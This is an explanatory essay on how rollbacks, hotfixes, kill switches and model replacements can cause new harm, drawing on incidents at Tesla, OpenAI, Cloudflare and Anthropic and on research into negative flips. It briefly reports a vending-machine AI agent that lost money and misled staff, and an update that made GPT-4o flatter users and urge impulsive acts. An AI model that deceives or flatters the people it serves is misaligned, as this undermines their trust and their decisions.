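Late on October 23, 2021, Tesla sent early-access customers version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a driver-assistance system that still needed a human driver. By the next morning, drivers were reporting false collision warnings and cars that braked for no reason. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), a defect notice it filed with NHTSA, two computer chips could stop communicating when a car woke from a low-power mode. The software then sometimes misjudged how other vehicles were moving.

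Elon Musk announced that Tesla was "rolling back to 10.2 temporarily", as Verdict reported. Claims Journal (2021) quotes NHTSA as saying that Tesla "uninstalled FSD 10.3". According to the filing, however, Tesla canceled the update on cars that hadn't installed it, and on affected cars it disabled forward-collision warnings and automatic emergency braking "and/or" returned the software to the nearest available version. Some users said they had lost FSD Beta entirely, according to Insurance Journal (2021).

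Tesla switched off emergency braking on some customers' cars, though the filing doesn't say how many. It began sending out a corrected version on Monday morning and turned the features back on in cars that had installed it. Most cars were probably without them for no more than about a day, but some may have waited longer. According to Tesla's original filing, dated October 29, 17 cars still didn't have the corrected version.

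Tesla's decision to switch off automatic emergency braking looks sensible. Tesla eventually counted 11,728 affected cars and 39 customer reports that were or might have been related to the fault, and it knew of no related crashes or injuries. If all the cars drove 30 miles without emergency braking, they covered about 350,000 miles. If the feature prevents one crash every 3 million miles, which is a rough guess, disabling it would have caused about 0.12 crashes. If leaving it on would have produced another 39 false activations, disabling it prevented more crashes than it caused as long as at least one false activation in about 330 would have led to a crash. A car that brakes hard for no reason on a busy highway could easily be that dangerous.

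This average doesn't show the risk to drivers who expect the car to brake in an emergency because they don't know that Tesla has turned the feature off. They may leave less room or look away for longer, and are worse off than drivers whose cars never had the feature.

### OpenAI locked out of its own fix

Knight's engineers could change their servers but didn't know which change would help. On December 11, 2024, OpenAI's engineers knew the cause of their failure almost at once but couldn't remove it.

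OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters, or groups of machines, using software called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a control plane, which manages the machines, and a data plane, which does the work, such as running models. To monitor its systems better, the company installed a new telemetry service on all the clusters. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the service made every machine send the control plane requests that took more work to handle in larger clusters. Larger clusters also had more machines sending requests, so the total load rose roughly with the square of the cluster's size. A cluster with 50 times as many machines as a test cluster would have had about 2,500 times the load.

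That explains why testing on a smaller cluster found no problems. The company had also checked how much processing power and memory the service used, but not how much work it gave the control plane. *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, points out that engineers did validate the change, and that the problem came from how it interacted with another part of the system.

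The services also relied on the control plane to find each other's network addresses. Machines kept copies of these addresses for up to about 20 minutes, so the services kept working for a while after the control plane failed. During that time, the installation spread to more clusters.

| Time on December 11 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:51–3:20 p.m. | OpenAI applies the change to all clusters |
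| 3:13 p.m. | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 p.m. | Customers begin to notice, and engineers identify the cause |
| 3:40 p.m. | The outage is at its worst |
| 4:36 p.m. | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 p.m. | All clusters have recovered |

Engineers could remove the telemetry service only through the control plane that it had overloaded. They simultaneously tried shrinking the clusters, blocking new requests to the control plane and giving it more capacity, and eventually regained enough access to delete the service. ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's API were down or badly impaired for much of the incident. Full recovery came four hours and 22 minutes after engineers identified the cause.

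More telemetry usually helps, but collecting it adds load to the system being monitored. An overseer who also sends commands through that system can lose the ability to monitor it and the ability to control it at the same time.

After this outage, OpenAI promised "break-glass" access to the control plane, an emergency route that works when the normal one doesn't. Six months later, on June 9, 2025, an operating system update cut many of its servers off from the network, and ChatGPT's error rate peaked at about 35%. Recovery took until the following afternoon. OpenAI says it took longer because the company lacked a different set of break-glass tools, for restoring the servers' connections.

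### Rollbacks at AI companies since 2025

Few published reports from OpenAI or Anthropic describe a rollback that caused or prolonged an outage. The clearest case came on July 25, 2026, when OpenAI updated some settings that were incompatible with the running version of an internal service. Logins and other functions failed in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Engineers rolled back the settings and restored service after about 51 minutes. They also tried to block the bad settings, but the block failed because of a bug that OpenAI found later. An automated process then replaced the old, working settings with the bad ones, and a second disruption lasted 34 minutes.

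Two days earlier, an infrastructure provider's faulty network maintenance had disrupted OpenAI's services. The provider rolled back the maintenance and restored the network by about 11:26 a.m. OpenAI's traffic was then dropped by the provider's automated defenses against denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a service with traffic. Full recovery took until 2:26 p.m. OpenAI doesn't say what set off the defenses. The return of so much traffic at once may have looked like an attack, in which case the rollback indirectly caused the second disruption.

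Removing an old workaround can have the same effect as a rollback, because it brings back the conditions that made the workaround necessary. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround to stop its models from occasionally dropping the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). Engineers removed it during a rewrite on August 26, 2025, because they mistakenly believed they had fixed the underlying cause. According to Anthropic's account, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the removal exposed a deeper bug that sometimes produced completely wrong results when the software picked out the most likely tokens.

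These cases don't show how often rollbacks go wrong. Successful rollbacks, such as the quick reversal of a code change in OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025), rarely get much attention. Many incident notices also omit what engineers did. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) says only that the company had implemented "a fix", which could have been a rollback, a restart or new code. A rollback that failed before the successful fix would not appear in such a notice.

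### When the overload outlasts its cause

Sometimes a system doesn't recover even after a rollback completely removes the original fault. Bronson and co-authors named this a metastable failure in 2021. A temporary problem pushes a busy system into overload, and the overload then sustains itself, often through repeated requests.

A hypothetical service can answer 100 requests a second and receives 80. If a user's app gets no answer within ten seconds, it resends the request, up to twice. The servers process requests in order of arrival and can't detect when an app has stopped waiting for one.

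If a fault stops the servers for five seconds, 400 requests pile up. The servers clear them in about 20 seconds, and everybody gets an answer in time. If the fault lasts 30 seconds, the apps start resending, and 4,800 requests are waiting when it ends. A new request then has to wait at least 48 seconds, so every app times out and sends its request three times. The servers receive 240 requests a second and spend nearly all their time answering ones that have already timed out, so the service stays down after the fault ends, even though the users and software are the same as before.

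| What engineers do five minutes after the fault began | Result |
|---|---|
| Roll back the change that caused the fault | No improvement, since the fault has already gone |
| Let in fewer users but leave resending on | The queue shrinks only if users make fewer than about 33 new requests a second |
| Turn off resending | The 42,600 waiting requests take about 35 minutes to clear |
| Turn off resending and discard the queue | New requests get answers at once |

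Restarting the servers also discards the queue, but it may empty the cache, where servers often keep copies of recent answers to save work. If this temporarily cuts capacity from 100 requests a second to 60, the usual 80 requests a second will overload the servers again.

Waymo's backlog during the blackout had a natural limit because stuck cars sent fewer requests. This example has no such limit, since an app that gets no answer sends more requests.

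A disruption at OpenAI on April 20, 2026, fits the pattern well, although the company's report doesn't use the term. A temporary fault hit a part of the login system that had little spare capacity. According to OpenAI, resent requests, caching and traffic routing then amplified the overload and prevented a normal recovery. Engineers had to reduce the load, move traffic elsewhere and keep cached answers for longer. ChatGPT was unavailable to some users for about an hour and 40 minutes.

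On February 3, 2026, at about 1:01 p.m., OpenAI disabled a settings change that had broken logins. Most regions recovered within minutes, but in one region repeated login attempts had slowed the system that distributes settings, so the correction arrived late and recovery took until 3:05 p.m. As in December 2024, the fix had to go through a system that the fault had overloaded.

A week later, a group of servers running GPT-5.2 lacked the capacity for the morning's demand. Engineers turned off some retries and rejected part of the traffic, much as the table suggests. But they also briefly assigned servers with incompatible settings, which OpenAI says caused a small number of extra errors.

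Lost capacity can cause the same spiral without a faulty update. On July 19, 2026, a regional copy of a database OpenAI used became unavailable during maintenance. Failed requests made caching less effective, which increased the load on other services, and the automatic safeguards didn't move enough traffic away. OpenAI restored service after engineers redirected the traffic by hand. This may not have been a metastable failure, because the database copy may still have been unavailable, but rolling back OpenAI's own software would have been just as useless.

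### Restoring an agent doesn't undo its actions

An AI agent can use tools such as email and a payment account to carry out tasks with little supervision. Many of the things it changes belong to other people, and rolling back the agent cannot undo those changes.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish while running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. An overseer could have restored the agent to its state on the previous day, but that would not have brought back the console.

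Restoring an agent from a backup can add to the damage if it also reverts the agent's memory. Suppose an agent pays 40 invoices in a morning and sends one payment to the wrong account. At noon, its overseer tries to correct the error by restoring a backup from midnight. The agent now has no record of the 40 payments, and if the invoices are still in its inbox, it may pay all of them again.

The overseer could restore the model's weights and leave its memory alone, but the memory may contain the false belief that caused the mistake. It is safer to keep the record of payments outside the agent and have the payment system reject any invoice number it has already processed. This prevents duplicate payments but doesn't recover the first one.

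When nobody can reverse an agent's action, the overseer needs a compensating action, a new action meant to offset the first. Database designers have used this idea since the 1980s for long series of transactions. How well it works for agents depends heavily on what the agent did.

| What the agent did | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Paid the wrong person | Ask for the money back | The recipient may refuse or have spent it |
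| Sent a false email | Send a correction | The reader may have acted on the first message or may never see the second |
| Ordered goods | Cancel or return them | Shipping costs, or live fish that the seller won't take back |
| Revealed a secret | Change the password, if the secret was one | Other secrets, such as a diagnosis, stay revealed |

Compensation can be expensive even when it is possible, as it was for Knight. Removing code couldn't cancel its trades, so Knight had to get rid of about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. It lost $460 million, or about seven cents per dollar of those positions.

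Anthropic's compensation for the Claude Code faults was much cheaper. Besides the settings changes, a bug had made the assistant repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning, and the company believes this also used up customers' allowances too quickly. Engineers fixed the bug on April 10, 2026, and on April 23 Anthropic reset the usage limits for all subscribers. The reset gave customers back some use of the service, but it couldn't return the hours they had spent working with a faulty assistant or repair any bad code they had already put into their own products.

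The order of compensating actions matters because an agent's later actions often depend on its earlier ones. If an agent has booked a flight and then a hotel for the wrong week, an overseer should usually cancel the hotel first. If the overseer cancels the flight first and the hotel then refuses a refund, the customer is left with a paid room and no flight there, when it might have been better to keep the flight.

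An overseer with partial information can also compensate for actions that weren't mistakes. If five of an agent's 500 emails were wrong and the overseer sends a retraction to every recipient, 495 people will start to doubt a correct message. To compensate only where needed, the overseer needs a reliable list of what the agent did, and the agent may be a poor source for it. Gardhouse and colleagues report that in its first trial, at Anthropic's office, the vending agent misled company staff and offered to deliver products in person. The bank's and the mail server's records are a better place to start.

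## Urgent fixes and kill switches that break something else

Unlike a rollback, which returns a system to software that has run before, a hotfix puts new code into a live system. Engineers writing one during an incident have less time than usual to find out what else it changes.

Urgent fixes are risky partly because they get less testing. To reach everyone who has the fault, engineers also often send them by a fast route that skips the usual precautions, so any mistake reaches everyone too. Emergency controls such as kill switches depend on code that rarely runs, so their bugs can go unnoticed for years, as a bug in the forgotten Power Peg code did at Knight Capital.

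A kill switch's good record is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. A switch that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of working 20 times in a row. Those 20 successes would also be little guide to how the switch would perform in a use unlike any of them.

### Cloudflare's kill switch

Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors and filter out attacks. On December 5, 2025, its engineers switched off an internal testing tool, which took down a large share of the sites the company protects. The software involved was ordinary automation, but AI companies also use switches to disable parts of their services and send settings to whole fleets of machines at once.

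The engineers were trying to protect customers from a critical flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites, that had become public that week. According to Cloudflare (2025), its firewall holds the body of each request in memory while checking it, and engineers were raising the limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte to cover as many React sites as possible. While rolling out this change gradually, they noticed that the testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customer traffic, so they turned it off through a different system, which updates every server within seconds.

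| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:47 a.m. | The order to switch off the tool goes out, and errors begin |
| 8:48 a.m. | The order has reached the whole network |
| 8:50 a.m. | Automated alerts go off, and staff declare an incident |
| 9:11 a.m. | Engineers reverse the order |
| 9:12 a.m. | All traffic is back to normal |

A rule with the action "execute", which tells the firewall to run another set of rules, called the tool. Staff had used the kill switch on misbehaving rules before, but never on an "execute" rule. The switch correctly skipped the test rules. The next piece of code tried to fill in the results of the "execute" rule, but the object that should have held them didn't exist, so the code crashed. Visitors got an error message instead of a web page.

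The crash lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who used both an older version of Cloudflare's software and its standard set of firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. The bug had been in the code for many years. Cloudflare's newer version, written in a programming language that prevents this kind of mistake, didn't have it.

The kill switch had a written procedure, and Cloudflare says its staff followed it, so telling engineers to be more careful or to stick to the rules would not have helped. The procedure was presumably based on times when the switch had worked, and nothing in it prompted engineers to ask whether anyone had tried the switch on this type of rule.

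The engineers were right that the tool didn't affect customers, but switching it off caused a crash that did. Because the change looked harmless, it was released with fewer safeguards than the buffer increase. A staged release would probably have revealed the crash on a few servers first. Cloudflare already knew that its fast system was dangerous, because on November 18 another security-related change had spread across the network and caused a longer outage. The company had since planned health checks and gradual rollouts for such changes, but hadn't finished building them.

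### Anthropic's degraded answers in 2025

When Cloudflare's fix failed, it produced error messages that set off alarms within three minutes. A faulty change to a language model may produce answers that are only somewhat worse. Anthropic's models gave degraded answers, on and off, for more than a month in 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the trouble to these faults:

| Fault | Began | What it did | Repair |
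|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | August 5 | Sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | New routing on September 4, in place everywhere by September 18 |
| Wrongly configured chips | August 25 | Put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code | Rollback on September 2 |
| A bug in choosing the next token | August 25–26 | Sometimes dropped the most likely token | Rollbacks between September 4 and 12, then a more exact calculation |

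The last of these is the bug that engineers exposed by removing the workaround from December 2024. They believed they had fixed the underlying cause, a rounding mismatch. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens as the most likely. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the top-ranked tokens. Before removing a workaround, engineers need to know every problem it suppresses, including any its author didn't know about.

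The bug was also hard to catch because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on what had run just before or whether debugging tools were on.

Users noticed the decline before Anthropic's evaluations detected it. The company says the evaluations weren't sensitive enough, and some arithmetic shows why. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right, its score on 1,000 fresh questions will typically vary by about 1.3 percentage points by chance. The routing fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Even if it had made all of those answers wrong, the score would have fallen by only 0.64 points.

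On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports. A test would easily detect this if every affected answer were wrong, but Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If the fault spoiled only one in 20 of the affected answers that would otherwise have been right, the test score would again have dropped by 0.64 points.

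The average also doesn't show how unevenly the fault affected people. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Follow-up messages then tended to go to the same server, so one person could get bad answers all afternoon while a colleague saw nothing wrong. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to the traffic change. The faults also produced different symptoms on different machines, so the reports seemed to contradict each other.

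Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its staff can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't look at the exchanges they needed to reproduce a bug. These limits are deliberate and protect people. Finding an occasional bug sooner wouldn't justify giving engineers constant access to everyone's conversations. Feedback provides some of the missing information, but only when users notice a bad answer and report it.

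Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. InfoQ quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. His criticism is fair for the token bug, because a test that compared the shortcut with the exact calculation on many inputs might have caught it without anyone having to judge the quality of an answer. Such a test could still have missed the bug, though, since it appeared or disappeared depending on the use of debugging tools.

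According to Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), the company told users that it had identified the causes on September 12. That was 38 days after the first fault began.

### Reports from 2026

The decline of Claude Code in spring 2026 also came from changes meant to solve problems. Anthropic gives these dates:

| Problem | Change | Result | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
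| Long waits that made the program look frozen | March 4: less reasoning by default | Users found it less intelligent | April 7 |
| Slow restarts of idle sessions | March 26: discard old reasoning once, after an hour's idleness | A bug discarded it again at every turn | April 10 |
| Wordy answers | April 16: at most 25 words between actions and 100 in most final replies | Worse code | April 20 |

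None of these was an emergency. Anthropic tested the word limits for several weeks and saw no decline. After users complained, it ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. The session bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of tests and use by the company's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to notice.

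Haste can't fully explain why some fixes break things. Extra testing time helps only if someone tests the right situation, and testers can easily overlook a session left open over lunch or an "execute" rule.

Users can also be wrong about the cause of a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that, after complaints about OpenAI's Codex, Tibo's team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. The team did find several smaller problems, along with shifts in behavior that new features had encouraged. An overseer who responds to every wave of complaints with an urgent fix may change things that were working.

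According to OpenAI, the settings change that broke logins on February 3, 2026 had passed its tests in staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system, but engineers could still switch it off quickly. OpenAI also reports that a week later, engineers assigned incompatible servers, which caused extra errors for a different group of customers, users of the cheaper ChatGPT Go plan.

The failed block on July 25 is closer to the Cloudflare case, because an emergency control didn't work when engineers needed it. OpenAI has since fixed the bug and says it is making sure that blocks apply to the correct components.

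### Right answers that become wrong

Even a successful update to a model usually causes errors in some cases that the old model got right. Researchers call these cases negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as their share of all cases.

Suppose an update raises accuracy from 80% to 82%, while 5% of cases flip from right to wrong:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
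|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 75% | 5% | 80% |
| Old model wrong | 7% | 13% | 20% |
| Total | 82% | 18% | 100% |

The company sees a gain of two points. Users lose 5 of every 80 answers that used to be right, or one in 16.

Some researchers use the same name for the share of previously correct answers lost, which here is 6.25% instead of 5%. The difference is small in this example but large when the old model was often wrong. If it got only 40% right, a 5% flip rate would mean users lost one in eight previously correct answers.

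When a new model replaces an old one, the answers it newly gets wrong can matter more than the ones it newly gets right, because people learn where they can trust a system and stop checking it there. They therefore miss new errors on the kinds of questions the old model handled well. They gain little at first from the new correct answers, because they probably still look up the answers to questions the old model got wrong.

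### Better models, worse teams

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this with online workers. Each worker played a game with an AI adviser called Marvin, which labeled objects as defective or not. A worker who accepted Marvin's label earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead have the correct answer computed and earn nothing.

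Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its answer earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where it failed. It might be wrong about every blue square, for example, and right about everything else. After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the remaining errors were a subset of the old ones, such as only the small blue squares. For others, Marvin began failing on objects it used to get right.

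Workers earned more after the compatible update. After the incompatible update, they did worse than with no update, even though it made Marvin more accurate.

The payoffs explain why. A worker who has learned the original errors perfectly accepts 80% of Marvin's answers, all correct, and earns 3.2 cents a round on average. Suppose that after the update none of Marvin's errors, now 15% of the objects, are among the old ones. A worker who keeps following the old rule accepts correct labels on 65% of the objects and wrong ones on 15%, so average earnings are

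0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents.

Once the worker learns the new pattern, earnings rise to 3.4 cents a round. The update lowers earnings by 3 cents a round until then and raises them by 0.2 cents a round afterward. With 75 rounds left, a worker who needs five or more rounds to adjust earns less in total than without the update.

This is an artificial game with a harsh penalty for mistakes, and none of the players is an expert who could spot a bad answer unaided. A real user who kept the updated system for years would also have more time to make up the loss. But in some jobs the early mistakes matter most. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a system's predictions about elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a system that is 98% accurate instead of 95%, but makes its errors on the elderly. The doctor may make wrong decisions about several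 patients before noticing, and the later gains go to other patients.

The same researchers checked how often ordinary retraining turns correct answers into wrong ones. They trained simple models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and hospital deaths, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Performance rose every time, but the new models kept only 40% to 76% of the old models' correct answers. The starting models were weak, so a mature product would probably lose fewer.

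Developers can reduce the losses by adding a penalty for new errors during training. If L is the usual training loss, they minimize

L + λD,

where D is the loss on cases the old model got right and λ sets how much weight those cases get. In the experiments, a moderate λ preserved more old answers at little cost in accuracy, while a high one sacrificed some of the improvement.

### Flips in language models

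Language models have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips in updates to several model families, reaching more than 60% in some cases, and more of them where the overall gain was small. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of open models. These are their figures for the move from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

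| Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Previously correct answers | Lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 | 29.3% |
| GPQA (multiple choice, advanced science) | +4.5 | 147 | 61 | 41.5% |
| GSM8K (school math problems) | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 | 2.6% |
| MATH (harder math problems) | +7.5 | 3,437 | 180 | 5.2% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | +1.2 | 125 | 15 | 12.0% |
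| MBPP (short programs) | +2.8 | 296 | 40 | 13.5% |

Luck explains part of the pattern. On GPQA, guessing gets about 25% right and the old model got 33%, so most of its correct answers may have been lucky. A new model can't be expected to repeat lucky answers. The models also answered the multiple-choice questions without working through them first. On the math problems, where they wrote out their reasoning and the old model was already good, they lost far fewer correct answers.

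The tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than those behind leading chatbots. Each model answered each question once, with Qwen3's reasoning mode turned off. For a current system that reasons at length, the loss on a typical question is probably closer to the math figures than to 29%. But even a 2.6% loss could be serious for someone who runs the same 10,000 queries every night and no longer checks the results.

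An update's overall accuracy gain doesn't reliably predict what share of previously correct answers it will lose. On MMLU-Pro, the updates that helped most lost a somewhat smaller share, as *MUSCLE* would predict. But on GSM8K, an update to the Mistral model raised accuracy by 12.7 points, and the updated model still got 23.6% of the questions wrong that the old one had answered correctly.

Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs that an overseer might use to predict which answers an update will break, such as the new model's confidence and how far its output had moved from the old model's. None worked across all tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This clearly helped in only one of three demonstrations, a small programming test. In another, overall accuracy fell slightly because the old model got some questions wrong that the new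 one would have answered correctly.

Companies can also cause flips by changing only the search tool that supplies the model with documents. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) tested three modern replacements for an older keyword search. All three found relevant passages for more questions overall. But when only the top result counted, they failed on between 8.6% and 37.5% of the questions that the old search had handled.

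Smaller changes did less damage. On one collection, the old search found a relevant passage in its top ten results for 1,600 questions. The replacements failed on 63 to 97 of these, while adjusting a single setting of the old search caused 20 or 23 failures. A narrow hotfix may therefore do less harm than a full replacement, but it can still break searches that used to work.

Combining old and new results cut the number of questions that used to work but failed after one replacement from 97 to 23. It also cut the net gain by 304 questions, from 1,177 to 873. That trade may be worthwhile when people rely heavily on the old successes, as they might with a hospital's search tool.

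### The price of waiting

Delaying a fix until engineers are sure that it breaks nothing also hurts people. If a flaw does harm a per hour until someone fixes it, waiting t hours costs at. Suppose testing during that time lowers the chance that the fix breaks something from q₁ to q₂, and that a breakage does harm B. Waiting is worthwhile when

(q₁ − q₂)B > at.

Suppose an hour of testing would cut the chance of a breakage from 5% to 1%, and a breakage would be as bad as Cloudflare's 25-minute outage. Testing would then prevent an average of one minute of outage (4% of 25 minutes). If leaving customers exposed to attackers for an hour is worse than that, the engineers should release the fix immediately, even though about one in 20 such releases will break something.

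A critical flaw that attackers already know about could easily pass that test, so Cloudflare's hurry over the React flaw is easy to defend. Using the fast system to change the testing tool is harder to justify. Cloudflare was already rolling out the larger buffer gradually, and sending the testing tool change the same way might have added little delay. Cloudflare doesn't say whether the tool was holding up the rollout.

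After the outage, Cloudflare locked down all changes to its network while it improved its safeguards. A short freeze makes sense, but it also delays the next security fix unless urgent fixes are exempt. The company is also changing its software to "fail open" in some situations, letting traffic through without a security score if a settings file is corrupt. This would keep websites up but leave them less protected.

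Caution can also prolong a fault for people still waiting for the repair. Anthropic corrected its routing on September 4, 2025, but took two more weeks to finish the rollout. Anthropic doesn't explain why it took that long. Some of that time may have been prudent testing, but the fault lasted longer for customers on the last systems to get the fix.

Safety fixes for AI models raise a similar problem, because they often make a model refuse more. For example, teaching a model to decline questions it can't answer can make it decline some that it used to get right. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) treats each of these lost answers as a kind of negative flip. Its method leaves the answering model unchanged and adds a veto, with a threshold calibrated on separate test data to limit how many correct answers the veto blocks.

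In July 2026, a fix of this kind helped Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 return to users after US export controls had blocked access to it. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks a particular jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, in more than 99% of cases. The Miami Herald reports that the classifier also blocks more routine coding and debugging requests by mistake. If, to invent some rates, one request in 100,000 used the jailbreak and the classifier wrongly blocked one ordinary request in 1,000, it would block about 100 ordinary requests for each attack it caught. That ratio would be acceptable if an attack could do serious damage and an interruption was only a nuisance. Anthropic keeps the interruption fairly small by passing blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and telling the user, so a programmer whose request was wrongly blocked still gets an answer.

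## Changing or withdrawing a model people rely on

A programmer whose request goes to Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Claude Fable 5 will probably still get working code. But some people rely on a particular model's manner, and a replacement can leave them worse off even if it does better on every test. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days.

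### GPT-4o's last ten months

| Date | What OpenAI did | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|
| April 24–25, 2025 | Released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people | None |
| April 27–29, 2025 | Changed the model's instructions, then rolled back the update | Explained afterward |
| August 7, 2025 | Replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT | A passing mention at the launch |
| August 8–12, 2025 | Brought GPT-4o back for paying users | Promised "plenty of notice" of any later removal |
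| September 2025 | Sent some sensitive conversations to other models | A general announcement on September 2 |
| February 13, 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT | 15 days |

OpenAI's tests before the April update looked good, and people in a small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had discussed the risk of flattery for a while, but no test before release measured it. The company released the update anyway. It didn't announce the change, because it expected the effect to be subtle. But the updated model fueled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse.

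A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was probably part of the cause, since such ratings can favor agreeable answers. The trial had the same weakness because it also relied on what people liked at the time.

The rollback probably hurt few people, because users had only had the flattering version for a few days. By August, though, many had been talking to GPT-4o for over a year. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes release notes saying that old GPT-4o conversations would now open in GPT-5. ChatGPT users got no transition period, although software developers could still use the old model through OpenAI's API. Sherwood News' *OpenAI backtracks on plan to mothball old AI models after user outcry* reports that an employee demonstrated GPT-5 at the launch by having it write a "eulogy" for the models it was replacing.

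OpenAI knew before it removed GPT-4o that some users were attached to the model. The week before, it had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company had been tracking attachment closely "for the past year or so", in a post reproduced by Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*. Yet Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said the "level of attachment" had surprised him, according to Heath (2025), in *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*. The company seems to have removed the model without finding out how strong the attachment was.

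Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that Altman called the sudden removal of GPT-4o a mistake. But OpenAI restored the model only for paying customers, whose plans started at $20 a month, according to VentureBeat. A free user who talked to GPT-4o every night lost it on August 7 and could get it back only by paying.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models had adjustable warmth and tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI says business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, 64 days after the announcement. Later that year, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

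Fifteen days is hard to call "plenty", especially when o3, a model better known for reasoning than for warmth, got six times as long. A safety problem could have justified the shorter period, but OpenAI didn't cite one in its announcement.

### What a 0.1% share can show

OpenAI doesn't say what the 0.1% is a share of. According to Willison, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If the 0.1% is a share of all of them, 700,000 people were choosing GPT-4o each day. If it is a share of paying users only, and we assume 5% of users pay, the number is 35,000.

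Both numbers leave out people who used the model on other days. If its typical user opened it two days a week, it would have three and a half times as many weekly users as daily users.

The share also depends on who could choose GPT-4o. Free users couldn't select it after August, so if the 0.1% is of all users, about 2% of paying users were choosing it each day, under the same assumption. OpenAI had reduced the share by restricting access and then cited the low share as a reason to end access altogether. The new default and improvements in later models presumably reduced the share too.

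Even an exact count would not show how much these people depended on the model, because it would treat somebody who picks GPT-4o out of habit the same as somebody who turns to it every night instead of calling a friend. Suppose retiring the model harms each GPT-4o user by h and benefits everyone else by b each, because OpenAI's staff can spend their time on better models. With a 0.1% share, retirement does more good than harm only if h is less than 999 times b. The 999 can be calculated from the usage data, but h and b cannot.

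Other data would give a better estimate of h. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) suggests looking for sustained daily use and repeated returns after a retirement notice, and surveying volunteers on how they would feel about losing the model. None of this requires reading anyone's conversations.

### The people who protested

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers coded every post. They found relational attachment, such as calling the model a friend or mourning it, in 402 posts (27%) and reliance on it for work or other practical tasks in 192 (13%). Another 59% fit none of the study's ten codes. In a farewell to "Hugh", their name for the chatbot, one person wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye".

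These posts came from only 381 accounts. People who join a campaign to save a model are presumably more attached to it than most, so the 27% isn't an estimate of the share of all the model's users who were attached. It also leaves out people who were badly upset and told nobody.

Lai also tested whether feeling forced was linked to the kind of protest people made, using lists of words to classify the posts:

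| How the post described losing the choice of model | Posts | Demanded rights or a say | Expressed grief or betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only indirectly | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| As a choice taken away | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
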